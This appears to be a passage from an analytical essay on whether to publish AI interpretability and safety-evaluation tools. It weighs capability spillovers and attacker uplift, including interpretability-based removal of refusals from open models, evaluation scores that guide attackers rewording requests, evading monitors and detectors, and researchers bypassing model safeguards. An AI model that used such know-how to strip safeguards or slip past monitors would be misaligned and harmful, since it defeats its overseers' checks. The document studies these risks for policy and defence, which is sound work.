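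**Would attackers have the knowledge anyway?** Attackers might discover it themselves or get it from one another. Most would struggle to build Gemma Scope, but anyone with Gemma's weights already has simpler ways to make the model misbehave. But an attacker without laboratory experience could not have written the biology answers. Even the score might help someone who can't judge for themselves whether a model's advice is any good. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another team would soon have published the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

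Attackers could use disclosed knowledge only if they understood it, and even then they might need further skill, money or equipment. Some defensive knowledge can also help attackers. The paper that introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that when Grover's articles were filtered through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Features from Gemma Scope could similarly help someone evade a monitor that relied on them, but only if that person could run the model and the code. The biology answers would help more directly, since a list of laboratory problems and their solutions is useful to anyone who has those problems, although that person would still need a laboratory.

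How much disclosure helps defenders depends partly on whether they would learn anything new. Gemma Scope gives academic groups autoencoders that many of them could not have trained themselves. In the biology example, the developer already knows its own score, but governments and other developers may not. Defenders, like attackers, must also be able to apply what they learn.

Revealing a tool for a model that anyone can download may attract many researchers to work on a solution. But few people outside the developer can do anything about a closed model's knowledge of, for example, virology.

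**Is there a fix, and can it reach everyone affected?** In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time. Fixing an open-weight model such as Gemma poses a similar problem, because Google cannot update the copies people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can retrain it or add a filter, and every user gets the change at once. But if a model's answers about biology help someone produce a virus, changing the model will not take them back, and there may be no vaccine.

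On these factors, Gemma Scope favours defence, mainly because attackers have easier options. The biology test's score and general method probably favour defence as long as the developer can act on them, but its questions and answers favour attack. The framework also gives more weight to more serious harms, so misjudging the biology answers would matter far more than misjudging Gemma Scope.

Shevlane and Dafoe are themselves less favourable to openness in AI, tentatively arguing that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, mainly because social habits are harder to fix than software. But they were writing in 2020, largely about systems that imitate human writing and speech. Their reasoning applies less to a tool that finds faults in a model, since developers can often correct a model more easily than society can change its habits. Their framework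 also covers only the security benefits of publication, so it leaves out holding developers to account, which may be one of the main benefits of revealing tools.

### The defender's advantage

Some interpretability researchers have made a more optimistic case. Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, starts with biosecurity. Making a virus more dangerous to develop a vaccine certainly produces a dangerous virus, but may not produce a vaccine. Better ventilation, or a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses, protects people without creating any new danger.

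Hobbhahn thinks interpretability helps safety more than it helps capabilities. He argues that people can act on an explanation of a network at once, for example by shutting down a dangerous model, whereas using it to build a stronger model takes further work. The tools work on weak models as well as strong ones, so nobody has to create a new capability to use them. Developers can run them during training, before deployment, and lessons from one type of network often carry over to another. Hobbhahn also regards understanding as close to necessary for alignment but not for capabilities, which developers can improve by trial and error. The reason he considers weakest is that fast automated tools might one day catch dangerous circuits as they form.

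Hobbhahn compares progress in alignment with progress in capabilities, so the "attacker" in his argument is not a criminal, and his argument supports premise 3 much more than premise 2. It also doesn't extend to every evaluation. A capability test on a helpful-only copy of a model is more like the virus experiment, because the testers start by creating a more dangerous version of what they are studying.

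Even for interpretability, Hobbhahn claims an advantage only if people use the tools correctly, and he thinks the advantage varies from tool to tool. General methods, such as those for finding circuits, have a clearer advantage than a detailed study of one phenomenon, which may have almost none. The advantage may disappear when researchers learn enough to improve a system without learning why it improved. His example is scaling laws, which help developers build more capable models that they still don't understand. He suggests sharing risky results with a select group.

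Hobbhahn doesn't treat every risk as a reason for secrecy. He saw some chance that a study of "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly learns to generalise, would eventually lead to stronger models, but he still thought it right to publish. The study's author replied in the comments that it was among the work that worried him least, because it concerned toy models far from the state of the art.

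In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares also supports the research but would restrict more of its results. He wants researchers to keep quiet about insights that could significantly advance capabilities, and to share them freely only within a network of people committed to not using them that way. He acknowledges that this would hinder research.

### A rule for the class or a presumption

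In their survey, Barez and colleagues defend openness while accepting that interpretability is dual-use, meaning that the same method can protect or harm. For example, if researchers publish the circuit behind a model's refusals, an attacker with access to the model might write requests that do not activate it. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers work with developers to fix a deployed model's faults before publishing the details, and withhold some analyses altogether. They also advise developers to test their safeguards against attackers who know exactly how those safeguards work. But they see dual use as a problem of responsible deployment and evaluation, not a reason to restrict interpretability research itself. They value openness because it lets others replicate results and discover failures that might otherwise stay hidden.

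This position is consistent if it calls for openness in the field as a whole and withholding of particular publications. It supports premise 2 less well because, according to the survey, advances in understanding complex systems have often strengthened offence and defence together, which leaves open whether defence gains more. Most of the survey's support for openness therefore comes from independent scrutiny, as in premise 5.

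Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because it compares revealing tools with acting tools and the premises are only about revealing tools. The conclusion would follow only if acting tools did worse on the same counts, and some do not. Weight editing, for instance, has also improved through successive published methods. Barez and colleagues report that early methods substantially damaged a model's general abilities and that recent ones have largely reduced this damage. Outsiders also need to alter activations to check a claim about what causes a behaviour, so premise 5 supports opening up some acting tools too.

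The four premises behind open disclosure are also generalisations, and small exceptions to each add up. If each premise held for nine out of ten revealing tools, and the exceptions were independent, all four would hold for only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the tools. The true exceptions probably overlap, which would raise the figure, but they may also include the most dangerous tools. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports large differences of this sort in what rival states could safely share. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities might leak information that bears on national security, while general software for running evaluations, such as the UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect, probably would not.

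One response is to judge each publication separately, but that can be too narrow. Shevlane and Dafoe recall an objection to OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, which was that the model's text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda. Later research began to remove that limitation. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a whole line of research, including the methods likely to grow out of it. "Revealing tools" covers many lines of research, from virology tests to circuit tracing, which is a reason to doubt that one rule would suit them all.

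Premise 5 may also be met without publication. Checking a developer's claim takes at least one independent person with the tool and access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers who have reasons to hold back details should publish as much as they can and give the rest to an independent third party. But a third party may be less independent than it appears. In the FrontierMath affair, OpenAI had a financial tie to the benchmark that the public did not know about. A few trusted examiners also cannot supply the many small improvements that come from wide use.

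The argument therefore supports a rebuttable presumption of openness better than a rule for all revealing tools. The tools would be open by default, and anyone who wanted to withhold one would have to give a specific reason. Maple and colleagues prefer to calibrate each release to its risk, without a default of complete openness. They would consider how severe a weakness is, whether attacks on it transfer to other models or work at scale, and whether developers can patch it. They would still allow publication of overall results, scoring methods, uncertainties and sanitised examples, so the two approaches would often release the same material.

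They differ mainly when the evidence is unclear, which is common. A presumption of openness then requires whoever wants secrecy to justify it. This makes sense for scores and methods, because the developer usually knows the most about the danger and may have a commercial interest in hiding a poor result. It makes less sense for material such as the biology answers, because nobody could reverse a mistaken release, which might do very great harm. For such material, a plausible account of serious misuse should be enough to justify secrecy, even without proof that an attacker would succeed.

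## Whether understanding models speeds the building of stronger ones

The third premise is that tools that reveal how models work do little to speed the building of stronger ones. Interpretability researchers have disputed this premise more than the others. Engineers usually find a machine easier to improve once they know how it works, and the same may be true of neural networks. If so, a published explanation of a model could help a company build a stronger one at least as much as it helps anyone make models safer.

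Hobbhahn was fairly optimistic on this point in his 2022 essay but less sure a year later. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), which he wrote with Lawrence Chan, concerns research that tries to work out the computations inside a network. It describes three ways this research could lead to more capable models. An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might happen to make it more capable. A finding might give someone else the idea for a better design. A tool might also shorten each round of development, because a team that can see whether a model has learned a concept can correct its training sooner. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of two examples of the second but none of the first.

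### The proportionality claim

Hobbhahn and Chan thought it likely that the better an interpretability tool is for safety, the more it also helps capability, in rough proportion. In symbols, a discovery that adds an amount of understanding *u* would have two effects:

safety benefit = *s*·*u*

capability gain = *c*·*u*

If *s* and *c* are the same for every discovery, better tools increase both effects and leave the ratio between them unchanged.

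On this view, the field's harmless record up to 2023 is only weak evidence that later work will be harmless. Interpretability had done little for either capability or safety, perhaps because *u* was small. The discoveries that safety researchers most wanted to share would also be the riskiest. No kind of discovery would be safer to publish for the same benefit, because every kind would carry the same ratio of risk to benefit.

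Hobbhahn and Chan held a more limited version of the claim. They considered probes less risky than fundamental insights into how networks work, and thought that one more circuit of a familiar type carried very little risk. They advised researchers to show the riskier work to a few trusted people first. This advice makes sense only if the ratio varies, so the claim is better treated as a tendency with important exceptions. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the impact. If so, a series of harmless minor publications is weak evidence that a major one will be harmless.

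Even strict proportionality would not settle whether to publish. Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that progress through understanding might be better than progress through scale and trial and error, because the resulting models might be easier to interpret. But they doubted this advantage would last, since other developers would soon modify the new designs by trial and error.

### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

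Both of their examples began with induction heads, the attention heads that let a model repeat an unusual surname after "Mrs". Anthropic researchers had argued that this mechanism explains most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, were looking for an alternative to attention. In a Transformer, the standard design for language models, attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead carries a running summary *x* from one token to the next:

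*x*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ₋₁ + *Bu*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ is the current input, and the matrices *A* and *B* determine how much of the old summary and the new input to keep. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but these models were worse than Transformers at predicting text. Fu and colleagues used two small tests to find out why.

In the induction head test, a model reads 30 tokens and must recall the one that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then, given "a", must answer "2". The scores below are for two-layer models.

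| Model | Induction head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (earlier design) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D (earlier design) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 (new design) | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier designs could not remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across a text, so they built H3 to do both. One part keeps a short log of recent inputs, moving each entry down one place at every step. Another multiplies stored information by the current input to measure how similar they are.

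They borrowed two tests from interpretability, along with a reason to think the tests mattered. The mathematics came from earlier work on state space models and on forms of attention that need less computation. They credited one of the tests, associative recall, to a 2016 paper on memory in neural networks, which appeared before anyone had described induction heads.

The gain showed up in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). Among models with about 125 million weights, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 and 24.9 for the earlier state space designs and 20.6 for a Transformer. A hybrid that kept two attention layers scored 19.6. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) then generalised the H3 design, guided by harder versions of the same kinds of test. Its 335-million-weight model matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20%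 less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, its replacement for attention ran 100 times faster than a highly optimised version of attention.

The influence of interpretability on this work is well documented, and Hobbhahn and Chan report that the researchers behind both papers confirmed it. Whether progress would have been slower without it is harder to establish, because we would need to know what the same people would otherwise have built. One hint comes from the H3 paper, in which Fu and colleagues combined the earlier Gated State Spaces layer with two attention layers and got a score of 19.8. The older layer therefore gave 0.8 of the H3 hybrid's 1.0-point advantage over the Transformer, and H3 added the other 0.2. Without attention layers, H3 improved on the older layer by 3.0 points, which suggests that the tests had found a real weakness but that two attention layers could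 mostly repair it.

Much of the gain in speed also came from techniques that don't require knowing about induction heads. H3 models could generate text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer because of their running summary, and a new algorithm for graphics processors made them faster to train.

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, though its author doubted that this type of design would become the state of the art. A commenter, evidently Chan, wrote that he knew of no advance credited to interpretability by researchers that had contributed to leading models or lasted as models grew. This reassured him only somewhat, because few new designs of any origin last, which makes each failure weak evidence, and because a single success could have a very large effect. He was writing only nine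 months after H3 appeared. Potts's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) still counted H3 and a later state space design, BASED, among the field's successes, but named no leading model that uses either.

### Whether to close the field

Hobbhahn and Chan also collected opinions from other researchers, who disagreed mainly about what would happen if interpretability began to work well. Lucius Bushnaq thought interpretability had not improved capabilities because it was still so poor. He suggested that proper alignment might require enough understanding to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. He expected anyone who understood networks that well to be able to build far stronger ones.

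Soares also expected success to bring danger, as he explained in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. In 2023 he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, but he expected it to find some before it learned enough to make AI safe. By then, he wanted researchers to be sharing their work only within the closed network he had proposed, which would span several organisations. He thought it much more important to stop publishing research aimed directly at capability. Bushnaq wanted vetting and confidentiality agreements, some of them based only on honour. He wanted to set these up early because doing so later might take time that researchers could not spare.

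A closed community would have to decide whom to admit. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid capability work. Excluding Anthropic would cut the community off from much of the field, while admitting its interpretability team would mean trusting the team not to share findings with colleagues who build models. A reader of Soares's post warned that if cautious researchers slow down or withdraw, the fastest progress may come from teams that prefer to share and see little danger.

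Neel Nanda was strongly against secrecy. He wanted a large academic field, and accepted that it would include people who were excited about capabilities. He cared more about which research people chose to do than about whether they published it. Before publication, he would ask whether a result directly helps capability researchers without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought that trying to trace indirect effects, such as a general insight that someone later builds on, would only paralyse people. But direct and indirect effects are hard to separate. Nanda gave induction heads as an example of a direct effect, yet that research helped capability by inspiring other people, and it certainly added to understanding.

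Stephen Casper questioned treating interpretability as a single category, arguing that its methods differ greatly and that basic machine learning research of any kind could produce risky insights. In his view, many interpretability methods are safer to publish because they make a network easier to interpret but worse at its task. One example is a "bottleneck" that forces a model to pass its information through a limited set of concepts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical uses of interpretability, likewise reports that models designed to be interpretable typically perform worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. But this argument does not apply to probes or sparse autoencoders, which examine an ordinary model without changing its performance.

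Others saw no special risk. A contributor identified only as Richard would have published almost everything. One commenter argued that publication would help interpretability more than capabilities in relative terms, because far fewer people worked on it. The commenter also thought that interpretability researchers were unlikely to improve training by accident when many others were trying to do so on purpose.

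A reader of the H3 case study argued that capability researchers would make more use of any shared discovery because there are more of them and their problem is easier. Another reader replied that the easier problem might make the discovery less valuable to them, since one more method adds little for people who already have several but may help a great deal if they have none. This reply weakens the case for secrecy only if the discovery offers a workable approach to alignment.

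A further proposal was to sort interpretability research by what it explains and to whom. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023), written for the organisation Convergence Analysis, Elliot Mckernon considers research into a model's values safer than research into its plans, because developers could use knowledge of how a model plans to make it plan better. He also thinks explanations for humans are safer than explanations for AI systems, which might use them to improve themselves. His main example of the danger, DeepMind's Chinchilla study, is less convincing. The study found a better way to match a model's size to the available computing power, and this led to a stronger model, but the finding came from comparing training runs, which did not require looking inside a network.

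### Gains reported since 2025

By 2025 some researchers were promoting interpretability as a way to improve models, which others had feared it would become. Potts urged the field to produce more concrete improvements in models and to rely less on AI safety for its justification. He argued that it had already contributed a good deal, including better ways for a model to represent word order, which helped make very long inputs possible. He is probably right about the field's influence if interpretability includes informal analysis of how networks behave, as he holds. But that definition covers much of machine learning research, so this influence doesn't justify special rules for interpretability tools.

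The most direct use of such a tool comes from Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, a project by researchers at Meta and two universities. They took an openly available sparse autoencoder for a small GPT-2 model and used it to help train models of up to 1.38 billion weights, about eleven times as large. For each token, the autoencoder lists the concepts active in the small model, and a calculation based on gradients selects those that most affect its prediction. The new model learns to predict the selected concepts as well as the next token:

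total loss = next-token loss + *λ* × concept loss

The setting *λ* determines how much weight the concepts get. The model then compresses its predicted concepts into a single vector and inserts that vector into the sequence it is processing.

The largest model matched the performance of standard training with 21.5% fewer tokens. This saves data but may not save computation, because the later layers now process an extra vector for every token. The method loses its computational advantage if each token requires more than 1 ÷ (1 − 0.215), or about 1.27, times as much computation as before. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses more computation than standard training on the same amount of text.

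They also compared it with ordinary distillation, which trains a new model on the small model's output probabilities and requires no interpretation. In shorter training runs, average accuracy on five tests was 48.7% with standard training, 49.1% with distillation and 49.7% with concepts. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a smaller model as a teacher. The 0.6-point gain over distillation is better evidence that interpretability itself helped than anything in the H3 case, though it comes from small models.

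*Locate, Steer, and Improve* collects many other reported gains. One group measured which attention heads had the most effect, then improved the model by fine-tuning only 0.01% of its weights. Another trained a single steering vector and matched the reasoning performance of models trained with full reinforcement learning. Researchers have also identified "retrieval heads", which models need for tasks with long texts, so engineers can save memory by letting the other heads store less. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports cheaper alignment training and more varied training data. Most of these results make a model cheaper to train or run, which can still speed development because a company can spend the savings on a larger model.

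These gains may not fully extend to the largest models. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, tracing a behaviour to individual components takes a prohibitive amount of computation above about 100 billion weights, and changing even a few neurons can badly damage a model's general use of language. Many of the efficiency methods it lists also measure only the size of certain activations or weights, which engineers could do without explaining what the model computes.

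Sometimes an improvement seems to come before its explanation. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a modified form of attention in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The change improved performance and removed "attention sinks", a fault in which the first few tokens of a text receive far too much attention. The researchers compared several versions of the change and identified two properties that explained why it worked. Their analysis may help later designers, but it does not show that understanding attention sinks led to this design.

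These cases leave little doubt that interpretability influences how people build models. They don't show how much later the same improvements would have arrived without it, since other methods were often available and worked nearly as well. They also don't confirm the proportionality claim. In August 2025, Potts thought that interpretability had improved models but had not come close to making AI safer. He cited the way OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattered users, which people noticed from its behaviour and OpenAI corrected, as far as the public knows, without help from interpretability. If he was right, interpretability had benefited capability more than safety. The balance may have shifted since, at least at Anthropic, which has used interpretability tools in testing its Claude models.

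For disclosure rules, the kind of finding matters more than whether it comes from interpretability. A probe for one property of one model does little to help a designer build a stronger one. A general account of how networks store or retrieve information could improve many models at once, so there is a stronger case for showing it to a small group first.

### Tests as development targets

Evaluations might speed development too, because a difficult public test gives rival teams a common goal and a cheap way to compare designs. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that more detailed evaluations shorten each round of development. H3 is again the clearest example, since its designers worked towards two tests small enough to run on two-layer models. Poli and colleagues then checked whether designs that did well on such tests also did well in larger models. If a small test does predict results in larger models,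 developers can use it to reject bad designs without paying to train them at full size.

Most published evaluations are less useful for deciding how to build a stronger model. A low score on a set of programming problems shows that a model has room to improve, but not which part of its design or training to change. The recall tests were more useful because failure on them pointed to a missing operation, which Fu and colleagues could then add.

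Publishing a test may also change little for the richest developers, who can pay for private ones, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Smaller companies gain more from a public test. Developers would work to improve a skill such as programming even without a public test, because customers pay for models that do it well.

Rising scores on a public test don't prove that the test sped up progress. Scores would also rise if models were improving anyway, or if developers tuned their models to the test, as Meta did for LM Arena. Contamination, where test questions leak into training data, can also raise scores. Better evidence would come from comparing progress on two similar skills, only one of which had a public test, using questions no developer had seen.

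How much an acceleration would matter depends on what the test measures. Publishing a blackmail test does some good if developers treat it as a target and their models really become less willing to blackmail people, rather than merely learning to pass the test. Most companies are unlikely to target a virology test, although some may want the same knowledge for medical research. The concern is greatest for cheap tests that diagnose weaknesses in general abilities, such as planning or memory over long texts, because developers can use them to choose between designs and almost any model would benefit from improvements in those abilities.

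## Whether knowledge of weaknesses helps attackers

A company may use a published finding to build a stronger model without intending harm, but some other readers will intend harm. The second premise in the argument for openness is that tools that reveal weaknesses help defenders more than they help these attackers.

An interpretability or evaluation tool can help an attacker in four ways. It can locate a weakness, such as the part of a model that produces refusals. It can score an attacker's attempts, showing which are worth developing. It can reveal which signals a detector responds to. Its test items can contain hazardous knowledge, which is useful even to someone who never attacks a model.

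### Locating a weakness

The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen et al., 2024) warns that attackers who understand how a model reaches its decisions can find its vulnerabilities more easily. In the best-documented case, people took a 2024 interpretability finding about refusals and used it to remove them from open models.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models without refusals on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. It found 3,471 original models whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately removed, all uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, most of them suited to ordinary computers. The totals are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and several uploads may contain the same weights.

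Only some of these models were made using the 2024 finding. At least one producer had been removing refusals by another method since January 2024, before the finding appeared. The finding therefore gave attackers an additional method. Defenders could also build on it. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) extended it into a test of whether a model's refusals match what is happening inside the model.

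### Scoring an attacker's attempts

DeLeeuw's test starts with a model's answer to a question about biology. A set of automated judges rates how far the answer refuses, complies, complies in part, hedges or evades, which gives a list of five numbers, *s*. A sparse autoencoder then measures how active five groups of features were while the model wrote the answer. The groups cover biology, hazardous vocabulary, refusal, hedging and deception, and they give a second list, *f*. A table of weights, *T*, converts the first list into the internal pattern one would expect to accompany such an answer. The divergence score compares the expected pattern with the measured one:

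*D* = 1 − cos(*f*, *T*ᵀ*s*)

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so *D* runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 2. If a model refuses while its features for hazardous content stay active, *D* is high. DeLeeuw calls this a shallow refusal and thinks a small change of wording might undo it.

The paper acknowledges that an attacker could use the scores as feedback while rewording a request. Without a score, an attacker who is refused learns only that the attempt failed. A score can show which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding, so the attacker can reword that one further.

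DeLeeuw published the tool under the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights and, unlike ordinary open-source licences, gives grounds for a civil claim against anyone who breaks it. The test has 75 prompts, and only people who sign a statement accepting the licence can get the 22 closest to real hazards. He also recommends that anyone who uses the tool to discover a new way to disable refusals tell the model's developer before publishing.

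These safeguards don't quite match the risk. The signed statement restricts access to the prompts, but the danger DeLeeuw describes comes from the scores, and the code that computes them is public. Only the licence restricts misuse of that code, and although it may well restrain a university or a company, it is unlikely to deter an anonymous attacker.

The danger is small for now because the scores are unreliable. DeLeeuw built the tool at a weekend hackathon and describes the evidence as preliminary. When he recalibrated it on prompts with different phrasing, the ordering of harmless and hazardous questions reversed, so the scores might mislead an attacker. The tool also requires access to the model's activations, and DeLeeuw computed *D* only for two small open-weight models, where attackers have easier options. If later versions work better, they will be more useful to both auditors and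 attackers.

Scores can also guide an attacker by showing which model to try. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, has a public tracker of how often leading models refuse. The researchers worry about people who gather information from several models by exploiting gaps in each one's safeguards. A tracker could show such a person where to start, although they could learn much the same by asking each model a few questions. It also lets everyone else see a lax developer's record, which an attacker's private trials would not do.

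### Showing what a detector looks for

Attackers who know which features a monitor checks could try to avoid activating them, just as they might avoid a published refusal circuit. Barez and colleagues raise this possibility but give no example of anyone doing it.

The nearest documented case is the experiment with filtered fake news that Grover's own developers ran. It shows that a detector can help someone produce text that evades detection, but not that any attacker has used one this way.

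A working copy of a detector is more useful to an attacker than a description of it. With a copy, an attacker can try one input after another in private until one passes. If the detector runs on a company's servers, each attempt leaves a record, and the company can suspend the account. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of whether language models help to design dangerous biological sequences, makes roughly this distinction by releasing the training code for its safety classifier but offering the trained classifier only to verified researchers. Someone with the code could still train a similar classifier, but they would need suitable examples, and the study's own prompts are also restricted.

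### Hazardous test items

A test of dangerous knowledge usually needs an answer key, which can teach readers that knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), its developers asked experts to flag any question that seemed to contain sensitive information before publication, and immediately removed the flagged questions. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question. The developers also had the publication assessed for compliance with United States export controls, including those on arms.

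The public version has 3,668 questions, including 408 on chemistry, according to *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023), a paper whose later version uses the test. The experts' filtering makes the test less informative, because they probably removed some of the questions that would have measured the danger more directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the questions cover knowledge that is a prerequisite for misuse, a component of it or close to it. They do not show whether a model could combine that knowledge in a multi-step task or help someone develop a weapon.

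A test of refusals contains less hazardous information because it needs no answer key. The tester only needs to know whether the model refused. *BioTIER* has 542 prompts, written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Models should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks: 249 on the highest-risk subjects and 149 on research that has legitimate uses but could be misused. They should answer the other 144, which check that a model doesn't refuse everything about biology. Even without answers, the prompts show what specialists consider most dangerous, and each has a label estimating how skilled the person asking would be. Marshall and colleagues plan to make the test available to AI developers so they can use it before releasing a model. They also propose that models answer the 149 intermediate prompts for verified researchers.

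Other developers have kept the full test and restricted who can see it. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* puts all its prompts in a single dataset, and its developers review each access request individually. They released the rest of the evaluation software because they believed people could already exploit the problem with public tools, while no comparable defence was available. This is a reasonable argument for publishing a defence, but it supports publishing the test only if the test doesn't make exploitation easier.

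A third approach is to hide the dangerous text and publish the rest. *BioDisclose* (2026), which tests whether models reveal dangerous biomedical details under pressure, allows redacting sensitive prompts and answers while keeping the labels and other data about each item. Outsiders can then recalculate the totals and compare models, but they cannot check whether the judges labelled a redacted answer correctly because they cannot read it.

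### The analogy with software vulnerabilities

People who argue for publishing a model's weaknesses often borrow from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why warning the vendor of a flaw and then publishing it usually works for software. A patch is often easy to write and removes the flaw completely. Many programs install updates automatically, and a repair to a website protects every visitor at once. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, since software has a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

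Secrecy makes more sense when outsiders have little to contribute. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who observed that armies keep the locations of their land mines secret because they would learn little from the public by publishing them. Publishing the answers to a test of hazardous biology knowledge would also bring few useful suggestions, unlike publishing a software flaw.

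The software analogy works best for some weaknesses in hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. For example, a researcher might find a phrase that makes a hosted model ignore its safety rules. Once the developer has fixed the model for every user, publishing the finding gives attackers little they can use against that model and helps other developers check their own.

Even for a hosted model, whether knowledge of a weakness helps attackers depends on whether a repair exists. A developer can easily block one phrase, but it is harder to remove a general tendency to comply when a user recasts a harmful request as fiction or research, because there are endless ways to phrase such a request. Publication after a narrow repair could show attackers a whole family of requests that still work. Before following the software custom of publishing after a repair, a researcher would need to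 test variations on the original attack as well as the attack itself.

The analogy to software disclosure mostly fails for model weights that people have already downloaded. Someone running unpatched software is usually the potential victim and wants the update, but someone running an unpatched open-weight model may be the attacker, who has no reason to install it. The exception is a business that runs an open model for its customers. Its position is much like an ordinary software user's, so a public warning could prompt it to install a better version or add a filter.

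Withdrawing a model doesn't solve the problem either, because copies of it remain available. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each model without refusals, spread over separate accounts and libraries that no single company controls.

A private report about an open-weight model is most valuable before release, when the developer can still change the weights. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes safeguards for open-weight models as immature but cites evidence that removing harmful topics from the training data can prevent misuse more robustly. After release, the developer can use this method only on the next model.

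### Publishing tools that attack computers

Research on AI agents that break into computer systems shows how authors have handled similar risks. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers on such agents from 2023 to 2026. The agents are built for penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but anyone who obtains an agent can use it to attack someone else's system. The review excluded benchmarks and capability evaluations, so its evidence comes from a neighbouring field and doesn't measure what evaluators do.

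| What the paper reported | Papers | Share of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that others could misuse the agent | 31 | 57% |
| Released the code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed attack prompts but did not release the code | 6 | 11% |
| Offered countermeasures specific to language models | 4 | 7% |
| Offered only general security advice | 13 | 24% |
| Took any concrete step against misuse | 8 | 15% |

Half of the papers gave readers code or prompts they could use directly. Eight papers took a concrete step, such as restricting access to the agent or, in one case, reporting newly discovered vulnerabilities to the vendors. By contrast, 91% described how they protected their own experiments from accidents, for example by running the agent in an isolated environment.

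In Happe and Cito's review of 54 papers, authors who released code or prompts were no more careless than the rest. Of the 27 papers with a release, 11 gave at least general defensive advice or took some other step, compared with seven of the 27 without one. Withholding code wasn't necessarily a safety measure, since most of the papers without a release gave no reason and only four of the 54 reported refusing or restricting release for security. The review covers only what authors wrote, so it would miss a private warning to a vendor. Happe and Cito assigned the categories themselves, using two language models as a check.

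Nine papers (17%) described getting around a language model's safeguards, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's provider. This matters for the software analogy because the provider of a hosted model cannot repair a weakness it doesn't know about. Researchers were already using prompts to suppress refusals in the two early papers from which the review traced later work. The practice has continued, perhaps because the weakness is hard to repair or because researchers consider it too ordinary to report. Happe and Cito favour the second explanation and want reporting to become standard.

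Several leading security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that do not meet their ethics requirements. Happe and Cito doubt that this will change much, since authors can satisfy most of the requirements by describing possible harms. They would prefer rules that require authors to report what concrete steps they took and which risks remain.

### Whether attackers would have managed anyway

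People who favour publication reply that attackers often find weaknesses unaided, and a good deal of evidence supports this. People were removing refusals from open models before the 2024 finding. Only one of the 54 papers on offensive agents reported new vulnerabilities, and the others mainly automated known attacks. DeLeeuw found that one model refused 65 of 75 prompts in one format and none in another. He published the result openly because anyone could have observed it by ordinary testing.

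The reply is weakest for people who can apply a published finding but could not have made it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Automating a known attack can widen that zone by letting people carry out attacks they had only read about.

Evidence that a publication helped attackers would have to show that they did something they would not have done without it, or did it sooner or more often. The models without refusals allow a rough test. In November 2025, an easy-to-use tool for removing refusals appeared, based on the 2024 finding. Producers uploaded about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

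The tool almost certainly contributed to the increase, but probably did not cause all of it. It accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, about 155 of the 338 models a month came from other methods, well above the earlier average of 89. Uploads may therefore have been rising anyway, or interest in the new tool may have drawn attention to the older methods. Comparing monthly uploads by method before and after November would help separate these explanations.

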